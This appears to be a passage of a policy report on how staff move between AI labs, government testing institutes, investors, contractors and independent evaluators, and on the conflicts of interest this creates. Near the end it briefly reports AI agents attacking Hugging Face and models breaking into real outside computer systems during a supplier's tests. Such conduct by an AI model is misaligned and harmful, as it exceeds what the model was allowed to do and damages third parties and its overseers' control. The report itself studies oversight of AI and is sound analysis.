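| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US testing institute, February 2025 | Anthropic executive, March 2025 | Under two months |
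| Matt Clifford | Chair of ARIA, September 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 | A few days at most |
| Paul Christiano | Adviser at CAISI, still in post | OpenAI Foundation director, September 2026 | None; he holds both posts |

### How much contacts are worth

The best-known estimate of the value of contacts comes from a study of lobbyists who used to work for members of Congress. *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012), examines how these lobbyists' revenue changed when the politician they had worked for left office. The lobbyists still know as much about law and procedure after the politician leaves, so a sudden fall in revenue should mostly reflect the lost connection.

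Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more powerful. The remaining 76 per cent also depends on the lobbyist's other friends in Congress and on clients who stay out of habit, so it does not measure skill alone.

Early 2025 was a poor time to hire Biden officials if AI companies mainly wanted contacts, because the people those officials knew best had just lost power. Anthropic still hired several of them, and it seems to have lost some goodwill as a result. White House officials complained about its hiring of Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, a former National Security Council official, according to Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*. Varnham O'Regan reported in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*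 that Anthropic later nearly hired a Republican to run government relations, then dropped the plan and promoted an employee instead.

The Revolving Door Project says the companies are preparing for the next Democratic administration, in which these people could be powerful again. That is a reasonable suspicion, and a company might well think such preparation worth a few salaries. But the hires would also make sense for a company that wanted expertise in export controls or military procurement, whoever was president.

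Anthropic's Democratic hires probably weren't the main reason for its trouble with the White House. OpenAI has hired more Biden officials, yet Axios described it in June 2026 as better than its competitors at navigating Washington. Anthropic had also opposed a proposal, backed by the administration, to ban state AI laws. Sacks linked the hires to Anthropic's policy positions when he accused the company of using liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

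A company that only wants contacts can hire a lobbying firm instead of a former official. Avenue Solutions, which lobbies for Anthropic, advertises three decades of relationships with Democratic members of Congress and their staff, the Washington Examiner reported. Anthropic also pays Ballard Partners, which has links to Trump. According to the Revolving Door Project, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and paid outside firms another $1.54 million. OpenAI's figures were $2.22 million and $660,000.

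### What Japanese companies got

The strongest recent evidence on officials who leave the executive branch comes from Japan, where civil servants typically retire at about 60 and take another job. Incerti (*How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door*, 2025) used government records of the first job that every reported former civil servant took between 2009 and 2019. About half (6,126) joined for-profit companies, and 6,314 joined nonprofits and public corporations.

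Large companies were selective about which officials they hired. Fifty-one per cent of the vice ministers and assistant vice ministers joined publicly traded companies, compared with 31 per cent of lower-ranking officials. The Ministry of Finance, which has great power over banks and budgets, placed 59 per cent of its retirees in such companies.

Incerti then found that after companies hired an official, their government loans rose more than those of similar companies that had not hired one. He used matched companies because those that hired officials were larger and already had about 12 times as much public debt as the others. Officials from the elite economic ministries accounted for the effect. Share prices also rose when companies appointed senior officials from those ministries.

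Matching does not rule out every other explanation. A company that is about to need a government loan may hire an official to help it apply, and would have borrowed more anyway. An expert Incerti interviewed said that banks hire more officials when they are in trouble. Companies with former officials also earned less than half the return on investment of those without. But the study may understate the value of the closest ties, because Japan bars officials for two years from joining organisations they directly oversaw, and the data cover only first jobs.

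Nonprofits with former officials as directors got larger government contracts, and those contracts contained accounting irregularities that contracts with comparable nonprofits did not. Incerti thinks ministries partly create these jobs themselves, so that recruits will accept low pay because they expect a good post later. American testing offices don't arrange jobs for their staff, but the prospect of a job at a lab may have a similar effect on recruitment. Incerti notes that the head of the British government's legal department has defended the revolving door for that reason.

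Companies can benefit from hiring former officials without harming the public. Incerti cites Barbosa and Straub (2020), who found that Brazilian medical suppliers with former officials on their staff offered the government lower prices. Lee and You (2023) found that American companies with connections to the US Trade Representative's office lobbied less. There is no obvious sign that connections have replaced lobbying at Anthropic, though the company might have spent even more on lobbying without its former officials.

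Japanese officials are usually generalists, and the people Incerti interviewed valued them more for their connections and access than for technical or managerial skill. His results are therefore more relevant to Osborne or Liddell than to Christiano. They suggest that a well-connected official can bring a company measurable benefits when the government has loans or other support to give out. For AI developers, this support could include defence contracts, export permissions or help with building data centres.

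### Procedure, security, credibility and safety skill

Former officials can offer companies knowledge of how an agency works, apart from any contacts they have there. A former procurement official can explain which forms to file, how a security review proceeds and which objections are likely to stop a contract. Emery and Faccio found that officials tend to move when their agency is issuing more fines than usual. This fits the idea that companies hire them for their knowledge, since companies need such advice most when rules are strictly enforced. Companies can also hire people with this knowledge from industry. Teresa Carlson, whom Anthropic hired as its first global head of public sector, had sold technology to governments at Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, according to FedScoop.

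Security expertise is harder to find outside government. OpenAI (2024) announced that retired General Paul Nakasone, who led the National Security Agency until early 2024, had joined its board that June and become a member of its safety committee. An AI developer has to protect its models from foreign spies, and few people know more about that than he does. But his former agency now also decides which models the government's voluntary testing framework covers. Even if OpenAI wanted him only for his knowledge of security, it may have gained useful contacts too.

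A respected former official can also reassure people. Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, joined Anthropic's trust in 2026, and Anthropic emphasised his experience of the crisis. He is an economist, so he is probably not there to judge safety tests. Ministers and the public may have more confidence in the company because of him, but that confidence is justified only if the trust does its job. Overseers who assume it does might check less themselves.

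A rough way to separate these motives is to ask whether the company would still want the person if everyone she knew in government had left. It would not if it had hired her mainly to reach former colleagues. OpenAI would probably still want Christiano. It employed him before he had any government experience, and his research there helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. The answer is less clear for Ball, whose knowledge of the current administration is recent.

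### The leavers' own case

Some officials had little choice about leaving. Political appointees lost their posts when the administration changed, and the Revolving Door Project accepts that attacks on the civil service may have pushed out senior career officials who had planned to stay, but it argues that they could have found work outside AI. They could have, but an expert on AI policy will get many of her best offers from AI companies, and taking one isn't evidence that she wants to weaken oversight. Still, an official who was pushed out can do as much for her next employer as one who chose to leave.

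Companies also need people who understand risks to the public. A developer whose model might help somebody make a biological weapon is safer with staff who have dealt with such threats, and a rule that barred all former officials would leave decisions about these threats to people with less experience of them. This defence of hiring former officials is strongest for those with real authority over safety and much weaker for those whose job is to win contracts or oppose legislation.

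*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) gave the fullest account of why someone might do more good from inside an AI company. Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, but stressed that these were subjective estimates. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But he argued that developers could do a lot without waiting for governments, such as slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about risks, and that he could help OpenAI do so.

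Christiano also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his good intentions are not enough, and OpenAI would have to do something outsiders can verify, such as delay a risky release or publish evidence it would rather have kept private. Even then, outsiders might not be able to tell whether he had made the difference, because other committee members may have wanted the same thing.

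The benefits of working inside a company have to be weighed against what the government loses. OpenAI can easily outbid the government for the next safety expert it wants, but the American testing centre will find it much harder to replace an evaluator with Christiano's experience.

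## What happens when people from AI companies and their investors enter government?

Few people can test an advanced AI model well, and most of them learned how at the companies that build such models. Many of the others have invested in those companies or done research funded by them. A government that hires nobody with such ties will have few candidates and will spend years training them. If it hires people with ties, some of them will test models built by their friends or by companies whose shares they own.

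The US Commerce Department has treated people with such ties very differently from one case to the next.

### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and later Anthropic, to direct CAISI, and replaced him within days. As a researcher at OpenAI, he had studied how people and other weaker supervisors might control more capable AI systems.

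The department's spokesman announced that it had selected Chris Fall. Mitchell reported that a Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Neither statement confirmed the reason for the change.

The reason comes from the Washington Post, which reported in April that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, the Post also reported that he had been asked to resign. Mitchell's account that he was still onboarding came from unnamed sources, and she had to correct her article, which first said he would leave CAISI. The two accounts may describe the same few days, since new employees often finish their paperwork after they start. Straight Arrow News later also blamed his ties to Anthropic, but this is weak confirmation because it may have relied on the Post.

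His time at Anthropic was no secret, so it is odd that it came as a surprise. The Commerce Department presumably knew about it and did not mind. Either the White House disagreed, or nobody had discussed it before the appointment.

The episode may affect future recruits more than it affected the centre's work that spring. A researcher who leaves an AI lab for government usually takes a large pay cut and may give up unvested shares. She has less reason to make the move if the White House might cancel her appointment in the first week because of something on her CV.

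### Was the objection to industry ties or to Anthropic?

Burns had also worked at OpenAI, but the reported objection concerned only Anthropic. Robert Hayes, a former executive at Elon Musk's xAI, joined the US Patent and Trademark Office, another part of the Commerce Department, in September 2025 and became its acting chief AI officer. In November the office exempted him from the conflict-of-interest law so that he could keep 22,100 xAI shares, according to Jacobin's *Elon Musk’s Grok Has Friends in High Places* (2026), which called the waiver "highly unusual". Hayes could therefore help shape policy while he still had money in a developer, whereas Burns, according to the Post, lost his position over a job he had already left. It is unclear whether Burns still owned Anthropic shares.

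The timing also suggests that the problem was Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk only weeks earlier, after Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted use of its models.

There was still a reasonable case against appointing Burns. The centre's director oversees tests of Anthropic's models, which a patent official does not. Burns had recently left the company, which was suing the government. If he had recused himself from all Anthropic matters, he could have done only part of the job. But recusal would also limit a director who had just left OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and there is no sign that the administration had a general rule against appointing such people.

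Paul Christiano, however, remained an adviser at the centre despite his earlier role on Anthropic's trust. The White House may have cared less about his tie to the company because he was an adviser rather than a director, or because the tie was older.

By September 2026, departments disagreed about Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that the company and President Trump were "in tune", while Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was still a supply-chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). One department might have welcomed a candidate with Burns's career in the same week that the other rejected them. A fixed rule, such as a one-year recusal from matters involving a former employer, would at least treat people from every company alike.

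In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That makes the financial interests of White House advisers more relevant to model testing than they were when the centre answered only to the Commerce Department.

### Investors and executives in policy posts

Several officials who shaped AI policy in Trump's second term came from venture capital or technology companies. None of the people in this table tested models, but most could influence the rules for AI developers or the government's dealings with them.

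| Official | Main industry tie | Government post | Known steps to limit conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm | White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, until March 2026 | Sold some holdings; got waivers for others |
| Emil Michael | Investor in xAI; former Uber executive | Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering | Promised to recuse himself; sold his xAI stake in January 2026 |
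| Sriram Krishnan | Partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | White House senior policy adviser on AI, until June 2026 | Left the firm |
| Michael Kratsios | Managing director at Scale AI, a data supplier to AI labs | Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Left the company |
| Scott Kupor | Managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz | Director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) | Agreed to give up some fund and board positions |

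Sacks's investments have caused the longest argument. He and Craft Ventures sold around $200 million of cryptocurrency-related assets. Axios (2025) reported that a June 2025 White House memo indicated he was also selling his holdings in companies such as xAI and Meta. But he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). That number does not show the investments' value or how much any of them depended on federal policy.

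The White House gave Sacks waivers that let him work on AI and cryptocurrency policy while keeping such investments. These are written exemptions from the law against officials handling matters that affect their own finances. The first, dated 5 March 2025, covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", as quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. Such matters include rules for a whole industry, but not a contract with one company. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website objected that Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public, so nobody outside government could check the claims the waiver relied on.

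Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in investments and that government service had cost him a lot of money. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees federal conflict-of-interest rules, had approved his waivers. Both sides may be right about the facts, since an official can lose money by selling some assets and still gain from policies that help the ones he keeps.

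In December 2025 Sacks helped shape an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for such a measure, so the order could be a sign of undue influence. But Sacks had long argued for a single national framework, and an adviser with no investments might have agreed with him.

His interests also differ from those of the largest labs. In July 2026, when officials were considering restrictions on Chinese AI models, he argued that the push mainly helped OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly". Start-ups in his portfolio could benefit from cheap Chinese models. An investor's ties may therefore make him lenient towards AI companies in general but set him against the ones that government testers examine most often.

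Sacks was a special government employee, subject to the 130-day limit. In September 2025 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) published a letter asking whether he had exceeded it. To reach the limit by then, he would have had to work on roughly three-quarters of the about 170 weekdays since the inauguration. Mitchell (2026) reports in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that his term ended in March 2026 because of the limit, and that he had not served the days consecutively. Sacks then became co-chair, with Kratsios, of a presidential council whose members include Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

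Emil Michael had more direct dealings with AI developers. Before his confirmation, Warren asked him to recuse himself from matters involving his former companies. He promised in his ethics agreement of 20 March 2025 (Office of Government Ethics, 2025) not to take part personally and substantially in matters that would directly and predictably affect his own finances.

IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* sets out what happened to his xAI stake, based on his disclosure forms:

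| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Michael reports a stake worth $500,000 to $1 million |
| May 2025 | He takes office |
| July 2025 | The Pentagon selects xAI's Grok as one of four commercial AI tools |
| 18 December 2025 | The Office of Government Ethics certifies that he will sell the stake |
| 22 December 2025 | The Pentagon announces another agreement with xAI |
| 9 January 2026 | He sells the stake for $5 million to $25 million |

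IBTimes UK put his gain at $24 million, but the forms give only ranges, which are consistent with any gain from $4 million to $24.5 million. The forms also do not show whether the Pentagon's business raised the value of his shares.

Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said no decent ethics lawyer would let a defence official keep AI shares while working on AI. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said Michael was "in full compliance with all ethics laws and regulations". Michael would have broken his promise if he had personally taken part in the xAI decisions while he owned the stake, but it is unclear whether he did.

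Michael has not been lenient towards AI companies in general. He told The Information that he would use export controls and other powers against labs that did not cooperate with the government (*Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). He also led the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, one of xAI's rivals. That dispute became public mostly after he had sold his xAI shares, and his stated reason for it was the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic's AI, which he described as a shocking discovery (Ma, 2026). But he could have been tough on Anthropic whether or not he favoured xAI, so the dispute is poor evidence about his treatment of xAI either way.

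Krishnan joined Andreessen Horowitz in 2021 and opened its London office, which focused on AI and cryptocurrency, according to the Milken Institute's *Sriram Krishnan*. In government, he was on a team that persuaded Google, Microsoft and xAI to give the government early access to their models, PYMNTS's *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs* reported. His experience as an investor may have helped, because he knew what companies would accept. He planned to keep advising the administration after he left and start an outside institution to influence AI policy, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. It is unclear what he did with his investments while in office.

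Kratsios worked in the first Trump administration before joining Scale AI, which labels data for developers including OpenAI and Google. If the reported plan goes ahead, his office would co-manage the testing centre, giving him more influence over how the government examines Scale's customers.

Kupor's office sets many of the terms on which technologists join the government, though it does not oversee AI developers. Fortune (2025) reported that, if confirmed, he would give up positions at some Andreessen Horowitz funds and on several boards. The Senate confirmed him that July.

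### Recruitment from the labs in Britain

UK AISI has relied heavily on people from AI labs. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, worked on AI governance at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, did research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce that became the institute, had invested in dozens of AI start-ups. When he took the job in 2023, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models, the general-purpose models that other AI products rely on.

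The institute's staff are mostly civil servants. The Civil Service Management Code requires them to declare shareholdings and other business interests that their official position could help them advance. They must then follow their department's instructions about keeping, selling or managing those interests. A manager can therefore treat a former lab engineer with a large shareholding differently from one who sold everything years ago, but the outcome depends on the manager's judgement. It is unclear how often UK AISI has told testers to sell shares or to stay away from a particular company's models.

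Selling shares can also be difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when most of these recruits joined government, so former employees could not sell their shares on a stock exchange and often had to wait until the company arranged or allowed a sale. A tester in that position depends on the company she is supposed to examine, even if she is trying to end her financial tie to it.

Exit agreements can cause a similar problem. In May 2024 OpenAI abandoned terms that could have stripped former employees of their vested shares for criticising the company. A tester who had signed such an agreement might have worried about putting her name to a critical report. An office that recruits from labs needs to ask about these agreements as well as shareholdings.

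### Loyalty to a past employer and hope of a future one

As soon as a recruit starts, an office can keep her away from her former employer's models, but it usually doesn't know where she will want to work next. A past employer's influence probably fades as friends leave the company and its products change, while the hope of a new job is likely to grow as an official prepares to leave. A short recusal at the start of an official's service can therefore help with ties to a past employer but does little about the hope of a future job.

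A former employee may also be unusually hard on her old company. She may have left because she thought it was careless, and she knows where to look for weaknesses.

There is less evidence about officials who come from industry than about those who leave for it. In *A Test of the Revolving Door Hypothesis at the FCC* (1979), the political scientist William Gormley examined votes at the Federal Communications Commission. Commissioners who had worked in broadcasting tended to support broadcasters more, but their political party mattered too. Votes alone cannot establish whether former broadcasters sided with the industry out of loyalty or because people who already agree with an industry are more likely to work in it.

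In *The Value of the Revolving Door* (2014), Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser found that a company's share price tended to rise when a president chose somebody with ties to it for a senior Defense Department post. Close competitors' prices did not change in the same way, so good news for the whole industry is an unlikely explanation. Investors may have expected favouritism, or thought that an official who understood the company's products would be more willing to buy them. The study measured investors' expectations and did not examine the officials' decisions.

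Municipal bond analysts are more generous towards their home states, which suggests that affection can influence judgement even when no job is at stake. However, none of this research shows how much a former lab engineer's loyalty would change her test results.

An AI office could look for such an effect by having recruits from different labs score the same results blind. If former OpenAI staff consistently rated OpenAI's models as safer than former Anthropic staff did, and the reverse held for Anthropic's models, loyalty would be a likely cause. If both groups were more lenient than academic scientists towards every lab's models, the cause would more likely be a shared outlook, which recusal from one company's affairs would not remove.

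### Short placements

An engineer on leave from an AI lab to work in government will probably return to the lab, so loyalty and the hope of a good job both give her reason to favor it throughout her placement.

The US Tech Force is the largest recent American scheme of this kind. OPM, under Kupor, launched it in December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 technologists for federal agencies, mostly early in their careers and for terms of about two years. Advertised pay was roughly $150,000 to $200,000. The partner companies, which included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to consider people finishing the programme for jobs. Some of them can also supply experienced managers, who take leave to work for the government.

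Tech Force members are federal employees while they serve. The law bars a company from topping up their government salary, although they can stay in some of its benefit plans. If a member has arranged to return to a company, the law treats that company's financial interests as her own, so she generally may not work on matters that affect it without a waiver. This would restrict somebody modernising a benefits website very little, but an engineer on leave from OpenAI who joined a testing office could not work on OpenAI's models without a waiver.

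A Tech Force member in a testing office might also leave just as she becomes proficient. The scheme is better suited to an office that needs a specific piece of software than to one that needs staff who remember how a company behaved in the past.

The Army's Detachment 201 requires far less time, about 120 hours a year. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve to serve as part-time advisers: Shyam Sankar of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth of Meta; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. They can keep their civilian jobs. Their service amounts to about 15 eight-hour days a year, which is too little time to run programmes but enough to get to know the senior officers who run them.

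The Army said it would keep the executives away from projects that could benefit their companies. It can enforce that rule fairly easily for a particular contract, but much less easily for general advice about where AI would be useful, because Palantir, Meta and OpenAI could all gain if the Army buys more AI. The executives might give the same advice if they owned no shares, but the Army may not have anyone on its staff who knows enough to tell whether they would.

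The Defense Department also has an exchange programme that lets a company's employee work for the department, usually for up to two years, while the company keeps paying her. The law forbids giving her non-public information that would be commercially valuable to her employer. If a testing office applied that rule to someone on loan from an AI lab, she could not see rival labs' confidential test results, and she would have an obvious conflict of interest in testing her own lab's models. She could still help to build testing tools, train permanent staff or write methods for others to apply.

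## How do contractors and outside evaluators connect government with AI labs?

Governments contract out technical work on AI mainly because they can't hire enough people to do it. A contractor can pay an engineer more than the federal pay scale allows, and an agency under a hiring freeze may still have money for contracts. Some work also needs skills or equipment that an office would use for only a few weeks a year, such as a laboratory that can check a model's advice on growing a virus.

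These purchases connect government with AI labs in ways that a count of officials' job moves can miss. An official may leave for a contractor that also serves labs, and a contractor's employee who has worked inside a government office may leave for a lab. One firm may also work for the government and the labs at once, which connects them without anyone changing jobs.

### Former Pentagon officials at defence contractors

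The best measurements of officials' moves to contractors come from defence. The Government Accountability Office's (GAO's) *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) counts the recent Pentagon officials who worked for 14 of the Pentagon's largest contractors. GAO matched the personnel records of everyone who left the Defense Department between 2014 and 2019 with tax records and the contractors' own staff lists for 2019.

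| People who left the department, 2014 to 2019 | Number | Working for the 14 contractors in 2019 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officials and acquisition officials | 100,660 | 1,718 | 1.7% |
| Everyone else | 1,397,222 | 35,314 | 2.5% |

Acquisition officials, who buy weapons and services or manage the programmes that do, made up 94 per cent of the 1,718. Only 102 had been generals, admirals or senior civilians, so retired generals on company boards are not typical of this revolving door. Nearly all of the 1,718 worked for companies that develop weapons, including 315 at Raytheon Technologies.

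The officials were no more likely than other staff who left to work for these contractors. That comparison is rough, because GAO counted only officials the contractors hired after 2016 and may have counted other staff over a longer period.

The contractors did not know how many former officials they employed. Ten of them reported 816, but GAO found 1,149 at the same companies. GAO could not identify who was missing from the lists because the law restricts the use of tax records. Contractors have no legal duty to keep such a list, and some said their personnel systems did not record which agency an employee had come from. A researcher who asked AI companies for the same count might get an undercount for the same reasons.

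The 2021 figures do not show whether any official favoured a future employer, or whether the officials worked on contracts connected with their old jobs. A 2008 GAO study of 52 contractors came closer to answering the second question. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2,435 former officials at those companies were subject to restrictions on their new work. At least 422 could have worked on contracts related to their former agencies, and at least nine on contracts they had overseen. GAO noted that this did not imply anyone had broken the rules.

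None of the 14 contractors was an AI developer, but one case in the 2021 report involves Amazon. In 2017 a product manager in the Pentagon's digital service was looking for a job there and elsewhere while working on a large cloud-computing contract. The department's inspector general later found that he failed to disclose his negotiations with Amazon and made false statements about them. The Justice Department declined to prosecute.

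### Research centres and commercial suppliers

Nobody appears to have published a similar count for AI. Federal spending records name the companies that win contracts but not the people who do the work, so there may be no public record when a contractor's employee tests models in a government office and then joins a lab. The available evidence consists of individual careers and business deals, and the kind of organisation involved in each one matters.

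Some contractors run federally funded research and development centres, which do long-term technical work that an agency can't do as well itself or buy from an ordinary supplier. These centres may see sensitive government information and other companies' confidential data. In return, they must stay free of conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies for federal work. MITRE, the nonprofit where Chris Fall worked before he led the American testing centre, runs several of them, including a cybersecurity centre that NIST sponsors. Fall moved between two bodies that work for the government, so his move does not connect the testing centre with a lab.

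RAND, another nonprofit, runs federally funded centres for the military and homeland security but also does research for private donors. Jason Matheny worked on technology policy in the Biden White House before he became RAND's president in 2022. He was also one of the first members of the trust that helps to govern Anthropic. For a time, he led an organisation that advises the government and also had a role in overseeing an AI developer, although he held no job at the company. He left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

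Commercial suppliers have more reason to serve both government and AI labs, because both are customers. Scale AI, Michael Kratsios's former employer, sells software to the Pentagon and data to AI developers. In February 2025 the company announced that the US AI Safety Institute had chosen it as the first outside evaluator authorised to test models on the institute's behalf. Four months later the AI developer Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their business with Scale after the deal, presumably because they did not want Meta to learn about their models. It is unclear whether Scale ever tested any models for the institute.

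Palantir, which sells data software to the military, agreed in November 2024 to offer Anthropic's Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies. People have also moved from Palantir to AI labs and to government. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, took the same post at OpenAI in October 2024. Michael LoSapio, who later held Stuckey's old job at Palantir, is the nominee to lead the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA. Companies everywhere compete for security executives, so neither move is evidence of a favour. But Stuckey knew how a large defence supplier meets the government's security requirements, which was useful to a lab that itself wanted to sell to the Pentagon.

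### Conflicts of interest in government contracts

Under American procurement rules, a firm has an "organisational conflict of interest" if its other business could make its work for the government less impartial or give it an unfair advantage over competitors. Suppose CAISI hired a company that also sells training data to OpenAI. The company might be lenient towards OpenAI's model. It might also learn from confidential tests of a rival lab's model what data that lab needs. If it helped write a testing standard, it could favour its own products.

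The official who awards the contract must look for such problems beforehand and deal with the serious ones. The agency can reject the company, give the sensitive part of the work to someone else, or require the company to keep the staff who test models apart from those who sell data. It can also waive the rules if it decides this is in the government's interest. When only a few firms can do the work, the agency may prefer a waiver to having nobody test the model.

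These rules apply only to government purchases. They don't cover evaluators hired by a lab, even if officials later rely on the results, or the testing agreements between the American centre and the labs, which are not purchases. An evaluator with a conflict that would bar it from a federal contract could therefore still write the safety report a minister uses to judge whether a model is a concern.

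Individual contractor staff face looser rules than officials. A civil servant who tests an OpenAI model while owning a substantial stake in the company generally commits a crime, unless she has a waiver or an exemption applies. That law does not cover a contractor's employee who does the same work. Contractors must screen staff for personal conflicts if they help an agency buy things, for example by judging bids, but this requirement does not extend to staff who only test models. If the contractor's employee goes straight to a job at OpenAI, the federal limits on what former officials may do for a new employer will not apply to her either.

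Bribery law can still apply to contractor staff, and an agency can write stricter terms into a contract, such as requiring staff to disclose shares and job offers as officials do. It is unclear what terms CAISI uses. Without such terms, an agency that replaced departing civil servants with contractors would lose some of its protection against conflicts of interest, while its records would show lower turnover.

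### Who pays outside evaluators, and who gives them access?

Outside evaluators are private firms or nonprofits that test AI models for a developer or a government. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the best known. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that most are small nonprofits and quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian as saying that the problem "as always, is money".

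METR relies on donations and has said that it does not take payment from labs for its evaluations, although they give it free use of their models. Refusing payment removes one reason to please labs, but METR still needs their permission to examine unreleased models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. Government testing offices that rely on labs' consent are in a similar position, but they have the backing of a state, whereas a nonprofit that loses access may have little left to do.

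Labs can also limit what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, but to judge a model's risk, readers may need the details that the lab most wants to protect.

Evaluators' staff also move to labs, as officials do, and nobody seems to have counted these moves either. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni are two well-documented examples. When they co-wrote a 2025 paper on monitoring the reasoning of AI models, Korbak worked at UK AISI and Balesni at Apollo Research. Both later joined OpenAI. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed them and a colleague, citing what a spokesperson told CNBC were violations of its policies on "sensitive company information". Korbak and Balesni said they believed the real reason was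 how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

Whoever is right about the dismissals, the two men's careers do not fit the usual worry that people who join a company stop caring about independent oversight. All three dismissed researchers had been closely involved in METR's report on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by Zvi Mowshowitz. People who have worked for both evaluators and labs can help an evaluator find out what happened inside a lab, but only while the lab lets them talk.

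### One supplier, four AI developers

In July 2026 Irregular, an Israeli firm, told four AI developers that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests it was running for them. Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached three outside organisations. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents, followed by Google. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular regarded all four cases as a single issue.

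Four of the world's largest AI developers gave Irregular some of their most dangerous testing. The firm has about 45 employees and has raised roughly $80 million from venture capital firms, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models*. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, acknowledged that the firm had made an error in the tests but said the models had then acted in powerful and unexpected ways.

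When labs share one testing firm, accidents can become rarer, but each one affects every lab. Suppose that any testing firm has a 10 per cent chance of making a serious mistake in a given year, and that a mistake causes an accident at every lab it serves. If four labs use four separate firms, the chance that at least one lab has an accident is 34 per cent, and the chance that all four do is 1 in 10,000. If they all use the same firm, both chances are 10 per cent. After an accident, labs that share a firm also have no unaffected evaluator whose methods they already know.

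It also gave one company control over information that the public and governments needed. In early August, when only three developers had been named, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the firm, citing a continuing investigation, would not say whether other clients were affected. Irregular may have owed its clients confidentiality, and it had warned the developers quickly. But anyone outside those companies had to wait for each developer to disclose its own case, and the disclosures were spread over seven weeks. A government office that ran the tests itself would have known about all four cases at once.

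Officials can't easily avoid relying on such firms. If a testing office has no specialist of its own who can tell whether a supplier's test is safe and well designed, it has to trust the supplier or hire another from the same small field. Buying tests therefore works best for an office that already has some experienced staff to check them.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman responded on 12 September by pledging the same. An embedded evaluator can watch how a lab trains a model and talk to the people who build it, whereas most outside evaluators test only a finished or nearly finished version.

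Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, a British AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture that had previously worked for the British government on AI safety. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Faculty's staff may still do honest work, but an unwelcome report could endanger a partnership worth far more to Accenture than the evaluation.

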